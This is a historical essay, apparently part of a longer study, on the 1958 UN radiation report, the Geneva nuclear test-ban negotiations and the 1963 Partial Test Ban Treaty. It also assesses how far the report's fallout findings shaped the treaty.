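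Zorin told the meeting that, according to the Committee, even the smallest dose of radiation caused genetic damage. Barco of the United States and Fourie of South Africa instead cited its warning that attempts to evaluate the effects could produce only tentative estimates. Zorin slightly overstated the finding, because the Committee had written that small doses were "liable" to cause damage. Otherwise, both sides reported its views correctly, since it was confident that small doses did some genetic harm but very unsure how much.

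Barco and Zorin also chose different figures for the dose. Barco pointed to the Committee's table of doses from each source, in which fallout looked small. Zorin emphasised how unevenly fallout came down. The Northern Hemisphere, where most people lived, received much more than the Southern, and people in Asia who ate mainly rice and wheat absorbed more strontium than people who got their calcium from milk. A speaker at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 895th Meeting* (1957) had already made a similar objection to averages, saying that fallout in the crowded middle latitudes of the north was 1.7 times the average, and up to ten times the average in some places.

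Lall argued that the averages themselves were weak because most of the data had come from a few countries and were "grossly inadequate" for calculating a worldwide figure. The Committee had found that strontium-90 landed mostly between 10 and 50 degrees north, but countries in that band had reported considerably different values. He also regretted that the Committee, through no fault of its own, had received no information from a large part of the world. He did not name China, but the Assembly's 1955 rules had barred Beijing from sending information.

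Of the six, only Zorin used the report as a direct argument for a test ban. He said it had "political as well as scientific significance", and complained that the Western powers had refused a Soviet proposal to end all tests permanently. Lall, who in October had led the campaign for an immediate halt, now mentioned testing mainly as a reason for more research, saying the Committee had to keep collecting data as long as tests continued. Fourie, whose government had opposed the Indian paragraph, agreed with him.

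Lall wanted unanimous support for a draft resolution from India and eleven other countries. The sponsors were all the members of UNSCEAR except Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, so in effect they were asking the Assembly to commend their own scientists' work. The First Committee adopted the draft unanimously on 8 December.

The resolution commended the Committee for its "valuable report", asked it to continue, and called for more data and studies. It contained nothing about nuclear tests, but it asked governments and organisations to pay attention to the Committee's suggestions and views, including the view that ending contamination by nuclear explosions would benefit human health. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union all voted for the resolution, and so voted to draw attention to this finding, although the text did not specify it.

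### The gains and costs of two debates

The Assembly protected the Committee by keeping the report separate from the argument over tests. Governments that had just voted against each other on testing could all support more research, and the Soviet Union did so even though the text left out the point it cared about most. The Committee kept its members, its mandate and its supply of data, all of which it needed to produce the stronger report of 1962.

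The First Committee voted on nuclear tests five weeks before it examined the report on their effects on people, so the report had no formal place in the decision to which it was most relevant. Some delegates mentioned the report in October, but nobody had to respond to it. Delegates could question its estimates in detail in December, after the vote.

A single debate would probably not have changed the result in 1958, because the majority against the Indian paragraph was mostly concerned about controls. It might also have done harm. If a delegation had proposed adding a call to end tests to the December resolution, the same governments would presumably have voted it down, and opponents could then have said that the Assembly had considered the health evidence and rejected its implications. The separation mattered mainly because the Western powers never had to explain to the Assembly why the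 security value of further tests outweighed the harm their own scientists had acknowledged.

The December debate also did not expand the Committee's powers. The Secretary-General had suggested several ways to widen its work, including research projects, conferences, technical assistance, an international laboratory and a monitoring service. Countries on both sides of the Cold War objected. France wanted the Committee to keep the first report up to date on an unchanged budget, and feared that a wider role would duplicate other agencies' work. South Africa said the Committee should not become an operating agency and should leave safety standards to the IAEA. The Soviet Union thought new functions would distract it. Barco was more flexible and would have let the Committee set its own priorities, but his government already had a large network of its own. He said the United States had helped set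 up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, had analysed about 25,000 samples, and had supplied about a fifth of the reports and papers the Committee received.

### The Canadian proposal of 1959

Governments soon acted on only one problem, the shortage of measurements that Lall had described. At the UN General Assembly's *839th Plenary Meeting* (1959), on 17 November, Howard Green of Canada introduced a proposal for wider monitoring of fallout. He noted that the Committee had asked governments for more such data in its 1958 report. Ten other countries, none of which had nuclear weapons, sponsored the proposal with Canada: Argentina, Austria, Czechoslovakia, Ghana, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway.

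The plan avoided the objections of 1958 because it did not need a UN laboratory. A country that could collect samples but not analyse them would send them to a country that could. Green offered to have Canadian government laboratories regularly test samples of air, water, soil and food, with 20 to 25 foreign stations supplying each type. He said the laboratories could be ready within a few months of other countries agreeing to take part. Japan made a similar offer without giving a number. The Committee would recommend uniform methods so that results from different laboratories could be compared, and its secretariat would keep track of who had samples and who had room to analyse them. Each laboratory would send its results to the Committee and to the country that had supplied the samples. The draft also asked the Committee to consider how to encourage genetic and biological studies. The UN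 estimated the total cost to its own budget at $51,600.

Green kept this proposal separate from the test ban, as the Assembly had done the year before. He said Canada wanted an agreement to end tests, but the world would need the measurements with or without one, because debris already in the atmosphere would keep falling for years.

His co-sponsor Czechoslovakia did connect the two. Nosek said that radioactive debris was now known to stay in the stratosphere for a much shorter time than the Committee had assumed, with a half-life of one to three years. He concluded that the present generation would receive five times the dose previously expected, and called for a permanent end to tests. That April the British government had instead concluded from similar evidence that the Committee's figures were unnecessarily pessimistic. Faster fallout brings down more short-lived isotopes, but it also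 leaves less strontium-90 and caesium-137 to come down later. The American figures of 1962 do not support anything like a fivefold increase.

He had better evidence on carbon-14, which his government had wanted the Committee to study more closely. Estimates of how much a bomb produced had risen since 1956, when scientists put it at 15 to 70 kilograms for every 10 megatons. By 1959 the calculated figure was 52 kilograms for fission and as much as 330 for thermonuclear reactions. This strengthened the carbon-14 objection to "clean" bombs, which relied more on fusion.

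The Assembly adopted the eleven-country draft as resolution 1376 (XIV). The Committee still depended on governments, which decided what to collect and whether to send it. But a country with no radiation laboratory could now find out how much strontium-90 was in its soil and food without asking a government that tested nuclear weapons.

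## How the negotiations ended in a ban on all but underground tests

Negotiators who wanted to end nuclear tests had to deal with fallout and cheating, which mostly involved different kinds of test. Worldwide fallout came from explosions in the open, while a well-sealed underground explosion released little or none. Cheating was easiest underground, where an explosion may produce only a tremor that looks like a small earthquake. An explosion in the atmosphere produces debris that other countries can collect when it drifts abroad.

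A ban on tests in the open would therefore stop nearly all the fallout and be fairly easy to check. The three nuclear powers signed such a ban in August 1963, after trying for almost five years to ban underground tests as well. They had wanted the wider ban because a country that can test underground can go on developing weapons. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also argued in 1959 that any permitted testing would leave an opening for countries that did not yet have the bomb.

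### The Soviet halt and the Conference of Experts

Until 1958 the United States would accept a test ban only as part of a larger disarmament agreement. The package it offered in August 1957 also covered weapons production, stockpiles and conventional forces (Delcoigne, *The Test Ban Treaty*, 1973). The Soviet Union rejected the package. When it announced on 31 March 1958 that it was suspending its own tests, the United States came under pressure to respond.

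The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked his advisers that April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises the record of that meeting and a report completed in March by a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all classes of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead. It also thought monitoring stations, inspections and flights could together detect most violations, although underground tests would be hard to detect. President Eisenhower, Macmillan and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed that scientists should study the question before governments decided anything.

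The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The scientists considered four signs of an explosion: radioactive debris in the air, pressure waves, radio signals and seismic waves. For a sealed underground test, only the seismic waves would reach a distant station. To distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations first record a push and others a pull. The method fails if background noise hides the first movement, as it may when the explosion is small or far away.

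The experts designed a worldwide system of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, with aircraft to sample the air and teams to inspect suspicious sites. They estimated that the system could detect atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. Their report of 21 August left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

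### The moratorium and the Geneva talks

On 22 August the United States and Britain offered to start negotiating on 31 October and to stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. Lewis Strauss, who had just left the chairmanship of the US Atomic Energy Commission, objected. Eisenhower replied that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union carried out a few more after the talks opened and then stopped too.

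The moratorium consisted of separate national promises, with no treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not do so. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, think the United States would have found it very hard to end the pause once it had begun, however badly the talks went.

The three powers held 353 meetings in Geneva between October 1958 and January 1962. The Soviet Union wanted to ban tests first and settle the controls later, while the Western powers wanted to settle the controls first. They also disagreed about who would run the control posts. The original Western plan put 61 people at each post and excluded citizens of the host country from the technical staff. The land posts alone would have required about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. Under the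 Soviet plan, the host country's own specialists would run each post, with one or two foreign controllers watching them, and each nuclear power could veto an inspection.

Both sides moved a long way from these positions. By the middle of 1960 they had agreed to divide the technical staff into thirds and were arguing about the nationalities of the last third. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the control organisation was no longer the main obstacle by then. The more serious problem was that the governments no longer agreed on what the experts' system could detect.

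### How the experts' agreement came apart

The experts had based their estimates for underground tests largely on one American explosion, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more underground tests in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. American scientists concluded from the new records that the first movement of the ground was harder to detect than the experts had thought, and that far more earthquakes resembled a small explosion. The White House announced this on 5 January 1959. A week later, Dulles warned Eisenhower that the change would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith". The Soviet delegation in Geneva refused to reopen the technical questions and insisted on the experts' report as the only basis for the talks.

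The American estimate was partly wrong because, as Burr and Montford explain, the Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had correctly challenged the figure, but the office's work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who advised the American government, told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in applying them to the Soviet Union was larger than the change the Hardtack data had made.

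A theory about how to conceal tests did more lasting damage. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker tremor. The air in the cavity spreads the pressure over a large area of wall, so the rock absorbs less of the shock. In the most extreme estimate, this could reduce the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton explosion look like a half-kiloton one.

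Hiding even a 10-kiloton test in this way would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a cube 100 metres on each side. John McCloy, one of Dulles's outside advisers on disarmament, thought the difficulties of digging it "almost insurmountable". But scientists who checked the theory found no mistake in it. After a briefing in July 1959 that combined Latter's calculation with the inflated earthquake figures, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

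Scientists from the three countries met in Geneva in November and December 1959 to try to settle both questions. They discovered that the Russian and English texts of the experts' report could be read as specifying different seismographs. The Americans quickly built an instrument to the Soviet specification and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of the American type. Within eight hours, a small earthquake showed that the American type recorded the first movement better. The Soviet scientists still rejected the Hardtack data because the instruments in Nevada had not matched the experts' specification exactly.

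Bethe had to present Latter's theory. He later said he had been "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that the Soviet Union might cheat on a massive scale. Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation, reported that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private and denied it in public.

Jacobson and Stein attribute the deadlock to both sides. They infer that the Soviet scientists could not accept any finding that implied more posts or inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans had no comparable instructions, but they thought nothing could be added to the system after a treaty was signed, so they made cautious assumptions about what it could detect. Science alone could not determine how much caution was appropriate.

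The Conference of Experts and UNSCEAR both reported in August 1958, but governments had asked the experts to design part of a treaty and UNSCEAR only to present its findings. The experts' report gave the negotiators numbers of posts, types of instrument and detection limits, and without it the Geneva talks would probably not have begun that autumn. But because the Soviet Union treated the design as an agreed text, the Americans could not correct an estimate without appearing to go back on a bargain. Sir Michael Wright, who led the British delegation, wrote in the collection edited by Delcoigne that statesmen were trying to base lasting policies on scientific advice, though honest advice had to change with the data. UNSCEAR's main conclusion about tests, that ending the contamination would benefit health, remained true when later measurements changed its estimates of dose, but did not help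 the negotiators with the question on which they were stuck.

### Partial bans offered and refused

In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission and an opponent of a full ban, became the first to suggest a partial one. He proposed ending atmospheric tests but continuing underground ones until scientists had solved the detection problem. Dulles refused because the Soviet Union could then break off the talks and blame the United States. But on 13 April, with the talks deadlocked over the veto, Eisenhower made a similar offer to ban tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres, with simple controls and no on-site inspection.

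Khrushchev turned down Eisenhower's offer and said he wanted a complete ban. He may also have had a military reason. That December, Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists in Geneva, said that his country had never carried out an underground nuclear explosion. If this was true, the offer would have ended every kind of test the Soviet Union knew how to conduct, while the Americans could have continued testing in Nevada.

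Khrushchev was more interested in an idea that Macmillan had raised with him in Moscow earlier that year, a fixed number of inspections each year that nobody could veto. He wrote to Eisenhower in May that "no large number would be necessary". From then on, much of the negotiation was about that number.

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning the tests that the experts' system could reliably detect. These were tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space as far as instruments could reach, as well as underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that nobody carried out smaller underground tests while the three countries did joint research on detecting them. Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed to pause these tests, but for less time than Khrushchev wanted. The length of the pause and the number of inspections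 seemed to be the only issues left, and the leaders planned to discuss them at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year, while the West wanted twenty.

John F. Kennedy's new administration presented a complete draft treaty in April 1961 and made further concessions, but the Soviet Union showed little interest. During the Berlin crisis that summer, it announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Two days later, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests immediately, with each country using its own instruments to check on the others. Khrushchev refused. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out about fifty tests, including one of more than 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing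 on 15 September and atmospheric testing the following April.

In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an indefinite pause in underground tests until the powers could agree on controls. This was close to the eventual treaty except for the pause, which the Western governments would not accept so soon after the Soviet Union had ended the last one. The Geneva conference closed in January 1962. According to Frank Barnaby, director of a Swedish peace research institute, who also wrote for Delcoigne's collection, 1962 had the most tests of any year so far, at least 133, 79 of them in the atmosphere.

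### Two drafts and a General Assembly resolution

The talks moved to a new disarmament committee of eighteen countries, eight of them outside both alliances. The Americans had begun a research programme called Vela, which showed that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had thought. They now expected 50 to 75 unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union each year, about two-fifths of their previous estimate. This allowed them to ask for fewer inspections and to let each country staff its own monitoring posts.

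On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. One banned all tests and included compulsory inspection. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no international controls. The Soviet Union rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because it would "legalise" underground tests. At the UN in 1955, the Soviet delegate Vasily Kuznetsov had stressed the danger of test explosions. The Soviet delegation now argued that nuclear war was a much greater danger than fallout, and that a partial ban would make war more likely by speeding up the arms race.

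Several of the eight non-aligned countries suggested combining the partial treaty with a voluntary halt to underground tests. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, answered, "Once bitten, twice shy."

The General Assembly adopted a similar compromise on 6 November, in the first part of resolution 1762 (XVII). It asked for all tests to end by 1 January 1963. If the nuclear powers could not agree on a full treaty by then, they were to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and suspend underground tests under an interim agreement, with an international scientific commission to help identify tremors. The *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian gives the votes. The United States and Britain were among ten countries that voted against the deadline paragraph, and the ten members of the Soviet bloc voted against the paragraph on the interim agreement.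 The first part as a whole passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. A second part, proposed by the United States and Britain, called for a full ban with "effective and prompt international verification" and passed by 51 to 10, with 40 abstentions.

The Assembly had recommended the same ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water that the powers signed nine months later, but it had also asked for a halt to underground tests. No test ban took effect on 1 January.

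### Why inspection blocked a full ban

The Assembly voted days after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean denied saying this. The United States asked for eight to ten, and later seven. Kennedy privately authorised his disarmament chief, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

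The two governments saw inspection very differently, which helps explain why such a small difference prevented a treaty. The Americans wanted inspection as a deterrent. If inspectors visited one in five unidentified tremors at random, a country that held five secret tests would have about a two-in-three chance of a visit to at least one of the sites. The Americans hoped to improve these odds by using intelligence to choose where to go. However, studies by the Stanford Research Institute had suggested that even a team at the right site would have only a small chance of finding radioactive debris, because it would be deep underground. The American scientists had mentioned this in Geneva in 1959 but decided not to emphasise it.

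Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had considered it a benefit in itself to have "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Secrecy partly made up for the Soviet Union's having fewer missiles than the United States, and even a few inspections might have weakened that secrecy.

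A compromise on the number of inspections would still have left other disputes, such as how large an area a team could search. Kennedy might also have failed to get a full ban through the Senate, where it needed 67 votes. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 for a full ban with seven inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought the proposed full ban was "not consistent with the national security". That same month, 34 senators sponsored a resolution for a narrower ban, on tests that contaminated the atmosphere or the oceans. Jacobson and Stein caution that nobody can be sure a wider agreement was out of reach, because American policy was never flexible enough to test Soviet intentions fully.

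The parties no longer needed inspectors if the treaty left out underground tests. American acoustic sensors had identified the Soviet explosion of 1 September 1961 almost immediately, and aircraft outside Soviet territory could collect the debris from such tests. But in 1962 American officials told the Senate that they could not detect atmospheric explosions below 1 kiloton without stations inside the Soviet Union. They also had no reliable way to find tests far out in space, and could not prove that an explosion had taken place in a Soviet lake. These gaps mattered less under a partial ban, because a government that wanted to test small weapons could legally do so underground.

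### Ten days in Moscow

Macmillan wrote to Kennedy in March 1963 to suggest sending a personal representative to Khrushchev, and in April he and Kennedy proposed high-level talks in a joint letter. The British minister William Waldegrave argues in the United Nations' *The Partial Test Ban* (1989) that Britain contributed most through this kind of persistence, and less in the final negotiations. Khrushchev agreed to the talks on 8 June. Two days later Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

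On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a pause in underground tests. There are several possible reasons, and it is hard to say which mattered most. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which was developing its own bomb. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese. The Soviet Union also had less to lose from a partial ban than in 1959, because it had since tested very large bombs in the atmosphere and begun testing underground.

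The talks opened on 15 July. Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham first asked for a full ban, but Khrushchev no longer accepted any inspections. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but his Soviet counterparts were all reportedly out of town or busy. After a few days the delegations turned to the West's August 1962 draft of a partial ban.

The Soviet draft had been even shorter and would not have taken effect until France ratified it. France had been testing since 1960 and opposed any ban, so the Soviet negotiators dropped this condition. They objected to a Western clause permitting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The Americans gave it up in return for a withdrawal clause, which they needed to satisfy the Senate. The delegations spent two days on that clause. In the final version, a country can leave at three months' notice if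 it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The Americans wanted this option in case China tested, and the Soviet negotiators avoided any wording that pointed too directly at China.

The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

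### What the treaty says about contamination

In the preamble, the three governments state that they seek an end to all nuclear tests "for all time" and will continue negotiating towards it. They also want "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". This states a purpose of the treaty but imposes no obligation.

It is unclear who wrote the treaty's phrase about contamination. Jacobson and Stein compare the treaty with the Western draft of 1962 and report that negotiators in Moscow added a passage on general disarmament to the preamble. They do not list the contamination phrase among the changes, so it may already have been in the draft. The phrase resembles UNSCEAR's 1958 reference to ending "contamination of the environment" by nuclear explosions, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because diplomats had been using similar language for years.

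Article I contains the binding rules. Each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The second phrase, added in Moscow, closes the exception for peaceful explosions. Article I also bans an explosion in any other environment if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. In practice, this rule applies to underground tests. The treaty does not otherwise ban them, so they are legal only as long as their debris stays within the country's borders.

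The history of the debris rule is clearer. The United States and Britain included it in their draft of August 1962, and the treaty repeats its wording. Jacobson and Stein give three reasons for it:

- Without flights over other countries' territory, a government could reliably identify a test only if debris crossed the border.
- A country might otherwise put "a shovelful of dirt" over a bomb and call the test underground.
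- Many sealed underground explosions leaked some radioactive gas or dust, as an American test called Gnome had done in 1961.

The first two reasons concern detecting or preventing violations, and the third allowed for leaks that stayed within the testing country's borders. The rule protects neighbouring countries from fallout, but the negotiators seem to have been thinking mainly about enforcement. It also falls short of the preamble's aim, because a country may contaminate its own territory with an underground test. Large countries with remote test sites, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, benefited most from this.

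The treaty also does not specify how much debris must cross a border to count as a violation. Barnaby pointed out that this left it unclear whether any trace was enough or only a dangerous amount, and that the Russian text seemed stricter than the English one. No international body was responsible for deciding. When debris from American and Soviet underground tests crossed borders, the affected countries treated the incidents as "technical" violations.

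### Less fallout, more tests

The treaty moved most nuclear testing underground. The table gives Barnaby's count of known and presumed explosions, including the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| | July 1945 to 4 August 1963 | 5 August 1963 to 1 July 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere | 379 | 43 |
| Underground or under water | 120 | 394 |
| Total | 499 | 437 |

Nuclear explosions rose from an average of about 28 a year before the treaty to about 44 a year in the decade after it. The United States carried out 261 of the later explosions and the Soviet Union 121, all of them underground. The Americans carried out the first within a week of the signing, on the day the Senate began its hearings. Barnaby concluded that the treaty had not visibly slowed the arms race, except by restricting the development of very large bombs, whose military value he doubted.

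The effect on fallout was much greater. Philip Farley, a former American disarmament official, wrote in Delcoigne's collection that annual strontium-90 fallout had dropped about tenfold since 1963. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because fallout in 1963 was unusually heavy after the tests of the previous two years and would have declined after any pause. But the pause that began with the 1958 moratorium had ended with the largest explosions in history, whereas none of the three powers tested in the atmosphere again after 1963.

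France and China conducted all 43 of the later atmospheric tests in the table. Neither country signed the treaty, which they saw as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their advantage. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France conducted atmospheric tests in the South Pacific until the mid-1970s, and Australia and New Zealand took it to court over the fallout.

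The three powers had promised in the preamble to negotiate for a full ban, but the talks made little progress for decades. Governments signed a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has not come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

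## How much the report contributed to the treaty

The IAEA and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) both credit UNSCEAR with the science behind the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but neither offers evidence for the claim. The IAEA's anniversary article credits the reports of 1958 and 1962 together. *Radiation Effects and Sources*, UNEP's 2016 booklet for general readers, credits the 1958 report alone with having "laid the scientific grounds" for the negotiations. The two texts are not independent, because UNEP provides UNSCEAR's secretariat, and Malcolm Crick, UNSCEAR's secretary at the time of the IAEA article, was one of the booklet's technical editors.

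If the report contributed to the treaty, it more plausibly did so by convincing governments that fallout was harmful enough to be worth stopping than by giving negotiators findings to work from. The science the negotiators argued about in Geneva was mostly seismology, and it came from the Conference of Experts. If the report did convince governments, they should have changed their policies after it came out, their leaders should have relied on it in their own papers, and the treaty should ban the tests that the Committee's findings gave reason to ban. It should also be hard to find another source that would have had the same effect.

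### Timing

The UN released the report on 10 August 1958, and Eisenhower offered to suspend tests on 22 August. The timing is weak evidence that the report prompted the offer, because the offer also came one day after the Conference of Experts reported, and much of the thinking behind it was older than either document.

In the first week of August, Acting Secretary of State Herter sent the White House science adviser, James Killian, a proposal to suspend tests for three years while the powers set up an inspection system (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*). A State Department working group had drafted the proposal on 28 April, more than three months before the UN report appeared. Herter enclosed a memorandum by Philip Farley, who handled disarmament for the department. Farley's main reason for a quick decision was that the Geneva talks were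 nearly over. He listed the release of the UN report as one of several "additional factors", along with the coming General Assembly and a possible debate in the Security Council.

Farley argued for the policy itself almost entirely on strategic and diplomatic grounds. He said a suspension would get inspectors into the Soviet Union, hinder other countries that wanted the bomb, and freeze an American lead in weapons technology. He acknowledged that people were worried about fallout, but thought that reducing it would not be enough politically. The report therefore seems to have had less effect on what officials decided than on when they felt they had to decide.

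The Committee could still have influenced policy before August, because American officials had been reading its drafts. But the Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, and Dulles was already worrying in April about "the moral isolation of the United States". Both came before Lodge warned in May that the report would increase the pressure for a suspension.

The link to the treaty is weaker still. Three years after all fifteen members of the Committee agreed that ending contamination would benefit health, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It had used the Committee's findings more than any other government. Its decision shows that a government could accept the findings, quote them against its opponents, and still test when it thought its security required it. The second report appeared in 1962, closer to the date of the treaty, but Eisenhower had first offered a ban on atmospheric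 tests in 1959.

### What the leaders relied on

If the report had persuaded the leaders, their private papers should refer to it. The published American papers contain much more about opinion abroad, Soviet weapons and inspection than about the report.

Eisenhower was interested in halting nuclear tests before the Committee existed. Burr and Montford quote him at a National Security Council meeting in May 1954, two months after the Bikini test: "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He thought accepting a moratorium would put the Soviet Union in a difficult position. His concern came partly from fallout, since the Bikini accident had helped turn world opinion against the tests, but it did not depend on the Committee's work.

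In the State Department's official history, *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists thirty documents from the spring and summer of 1958. By the editors' descriptions, one is about the UN report and three others deal with fallout. Many of the rest concern suspending or detecting tests. Because the editors chose which documents to include, these proportions are only a rough guide to how much attention the report received that year.

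Under Kennedy the emphasis on security was, if anything, greater. In March 1961 Fisk sent the new administration a technical review of the test ban (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). His list of the factors in any decision starts with military considerations and the means of verifying violations. Burr and Montford describe stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as one of Kennedy's central motives. At a news conference in March 1963, Kennedy said the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and called this the greatest possible danger. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one.

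Macmillan's main concern was also wider than fallout. In *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, Waldegrave quotes Macmillan's memoirs, which describe how he urged Eisenhower in 1959 to accept a ban on all tests, "whether underground or atmospheric". If Macmillan had cared only about contamination, he would have had no reason to insist on banning underground tests. There is less evidence about Khrushchev. His known letters and memoirs deal mainly with inspection and spying, and we can learn little from them about the advice his own scientists gave him.

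The US Senate's consideration of the treaty was similar. According to Time, the officials who testified for it in the first week were the secretaries of state and defence, the chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the director of the CIA. None of them testified as a health expert. According to FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), members of the Senate's armed services and atomic energy committees also took part in the hearings, and several weeks of debate followed before the vote on 24 September. In the part of the debate reprinted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, senators asked whether the United States could still use nuclear weapons in a war. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, assured them that it could, and that this was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty".

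Kennedy used health as an argument in public. In his televised address of 26 July 1963, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, he listed freedom from fallout second among four reasons for it, after easing tensions and before preventing the spread of weapons and strengthening American security. He conceded that the number of children with leukaemia or bone cancer might seem small compared with natural hazards, but said that fallout was not a natural hazard and that even one death or one malformed baby should matter. The Committee had made a similar distinction in 1958 between radiation that people can control and radiation they cannot. But Kennedy did not cite the Committee, and by 1963 he could have heard the argument from many people.

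The clearest references to the report are in the UN debates. In November 1958, Matsch listed its conclusion among delegates' reasons for urgency, and the next month Zorin used it to argue for a ban. Delegates were speaking for an audience, so these references show that the report was useful in an argument, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

### How well the treaty fits the findings

The treaty bans the tests that spread fallout around the world and allows most of those that do not. The banned tests were also largely the ones that governments could detect without inspectors, so the treaty would probably look much the same whether governments had acted on the Committee's finding about contamination or had ignored health entirely and banned whatever they could detect.

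The origins of the partial ban give better evidence of how much the report contributed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records that on 16 May 1958 Lewis Strauss told Dulles that, if it was politically important, the United States could announce that it would carry out future tests only under conditions that ensured no fallout. Lodge had sent his warning about the UN report two days earlier, but the memorandum does not connect the two.

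Two other opponents of a full ban went further that summer. Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicist Edward Teller sent a message that reached Dulles on 30 July. According to Farley's summary, they feared that public opinion would force the United States to end all tests, and they suggested two ways to avoid this:

- limit the fission fallout that the United States and the Soviet Union could each release outside their test sites to the equivalent of one megaton a year
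- ban such fallout completely and let everyone test underground

The limit would have done a good deal to protect health. A megaton of fission produces roughly 100,000 curies of strontium-90. By the UN working paper's figures, tests from 1954 to 1958 put about 2.2 million curies a year into the atmosphere, so the limit would have cut the two countries' combined contribution to about a tenth of that. But because the limit applied only to fission, it would not have restricted the carbon-14 from large fusion explosions. Farley also thought it would be hard to enforce by inspection.

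The alternative, a complete ban on fallout outside the test sites, is close to what the powers signed five years later. Libby and Teller suggested it less than two weeks before the UN published its report, and almost six months before McCone proposed something similar to Dulles. Dulles reacted badly to their paper, and Farley listed the objections: the ban would look like a retreat from earlier Western offers, let the Soviet Union escape inspection, and neither stop other countries from developing weapons nor freeze the arms race. Most of these objections applied equally to the 1963 treaty.

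Killian replied to Herter that the government should follow the State Department if it wanted to ease tensions and freeze Soviet weapons development. If it wanted to continue developing weapons while partly responding to public concern about fallout, he wrote, a limited ban like the commission's might be the way to do it. The treaty's form therefore reflects worry about fallout, but some of the first people in Washington to propose that form wanted to keep the worry from ending nuclear testing. They did not need UNSCEAR's report to know that the public was concerned.

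### Other sources of the same warning

By August 1958 the public could learn about the dangers of fallout from several other sources. The most important were two national studies published in June 1956, one by the US National Academy of Sciences and one by the British Medical Research Council.

The American academy had found that the dose from fallout so far was small beside natural radiation and medical X-rays, provided that testing did not increase much, but it did not call the dose harmless. Hirsch (1956), in *AEC Staff Report on NAS Radiation Study*, gave officials who coordinated national security policy the main points, including the statement that there was "no safe dose of radiation in genetic terms". Essentially the same finding made the UN Committee's paragraph on tests possible two years later.

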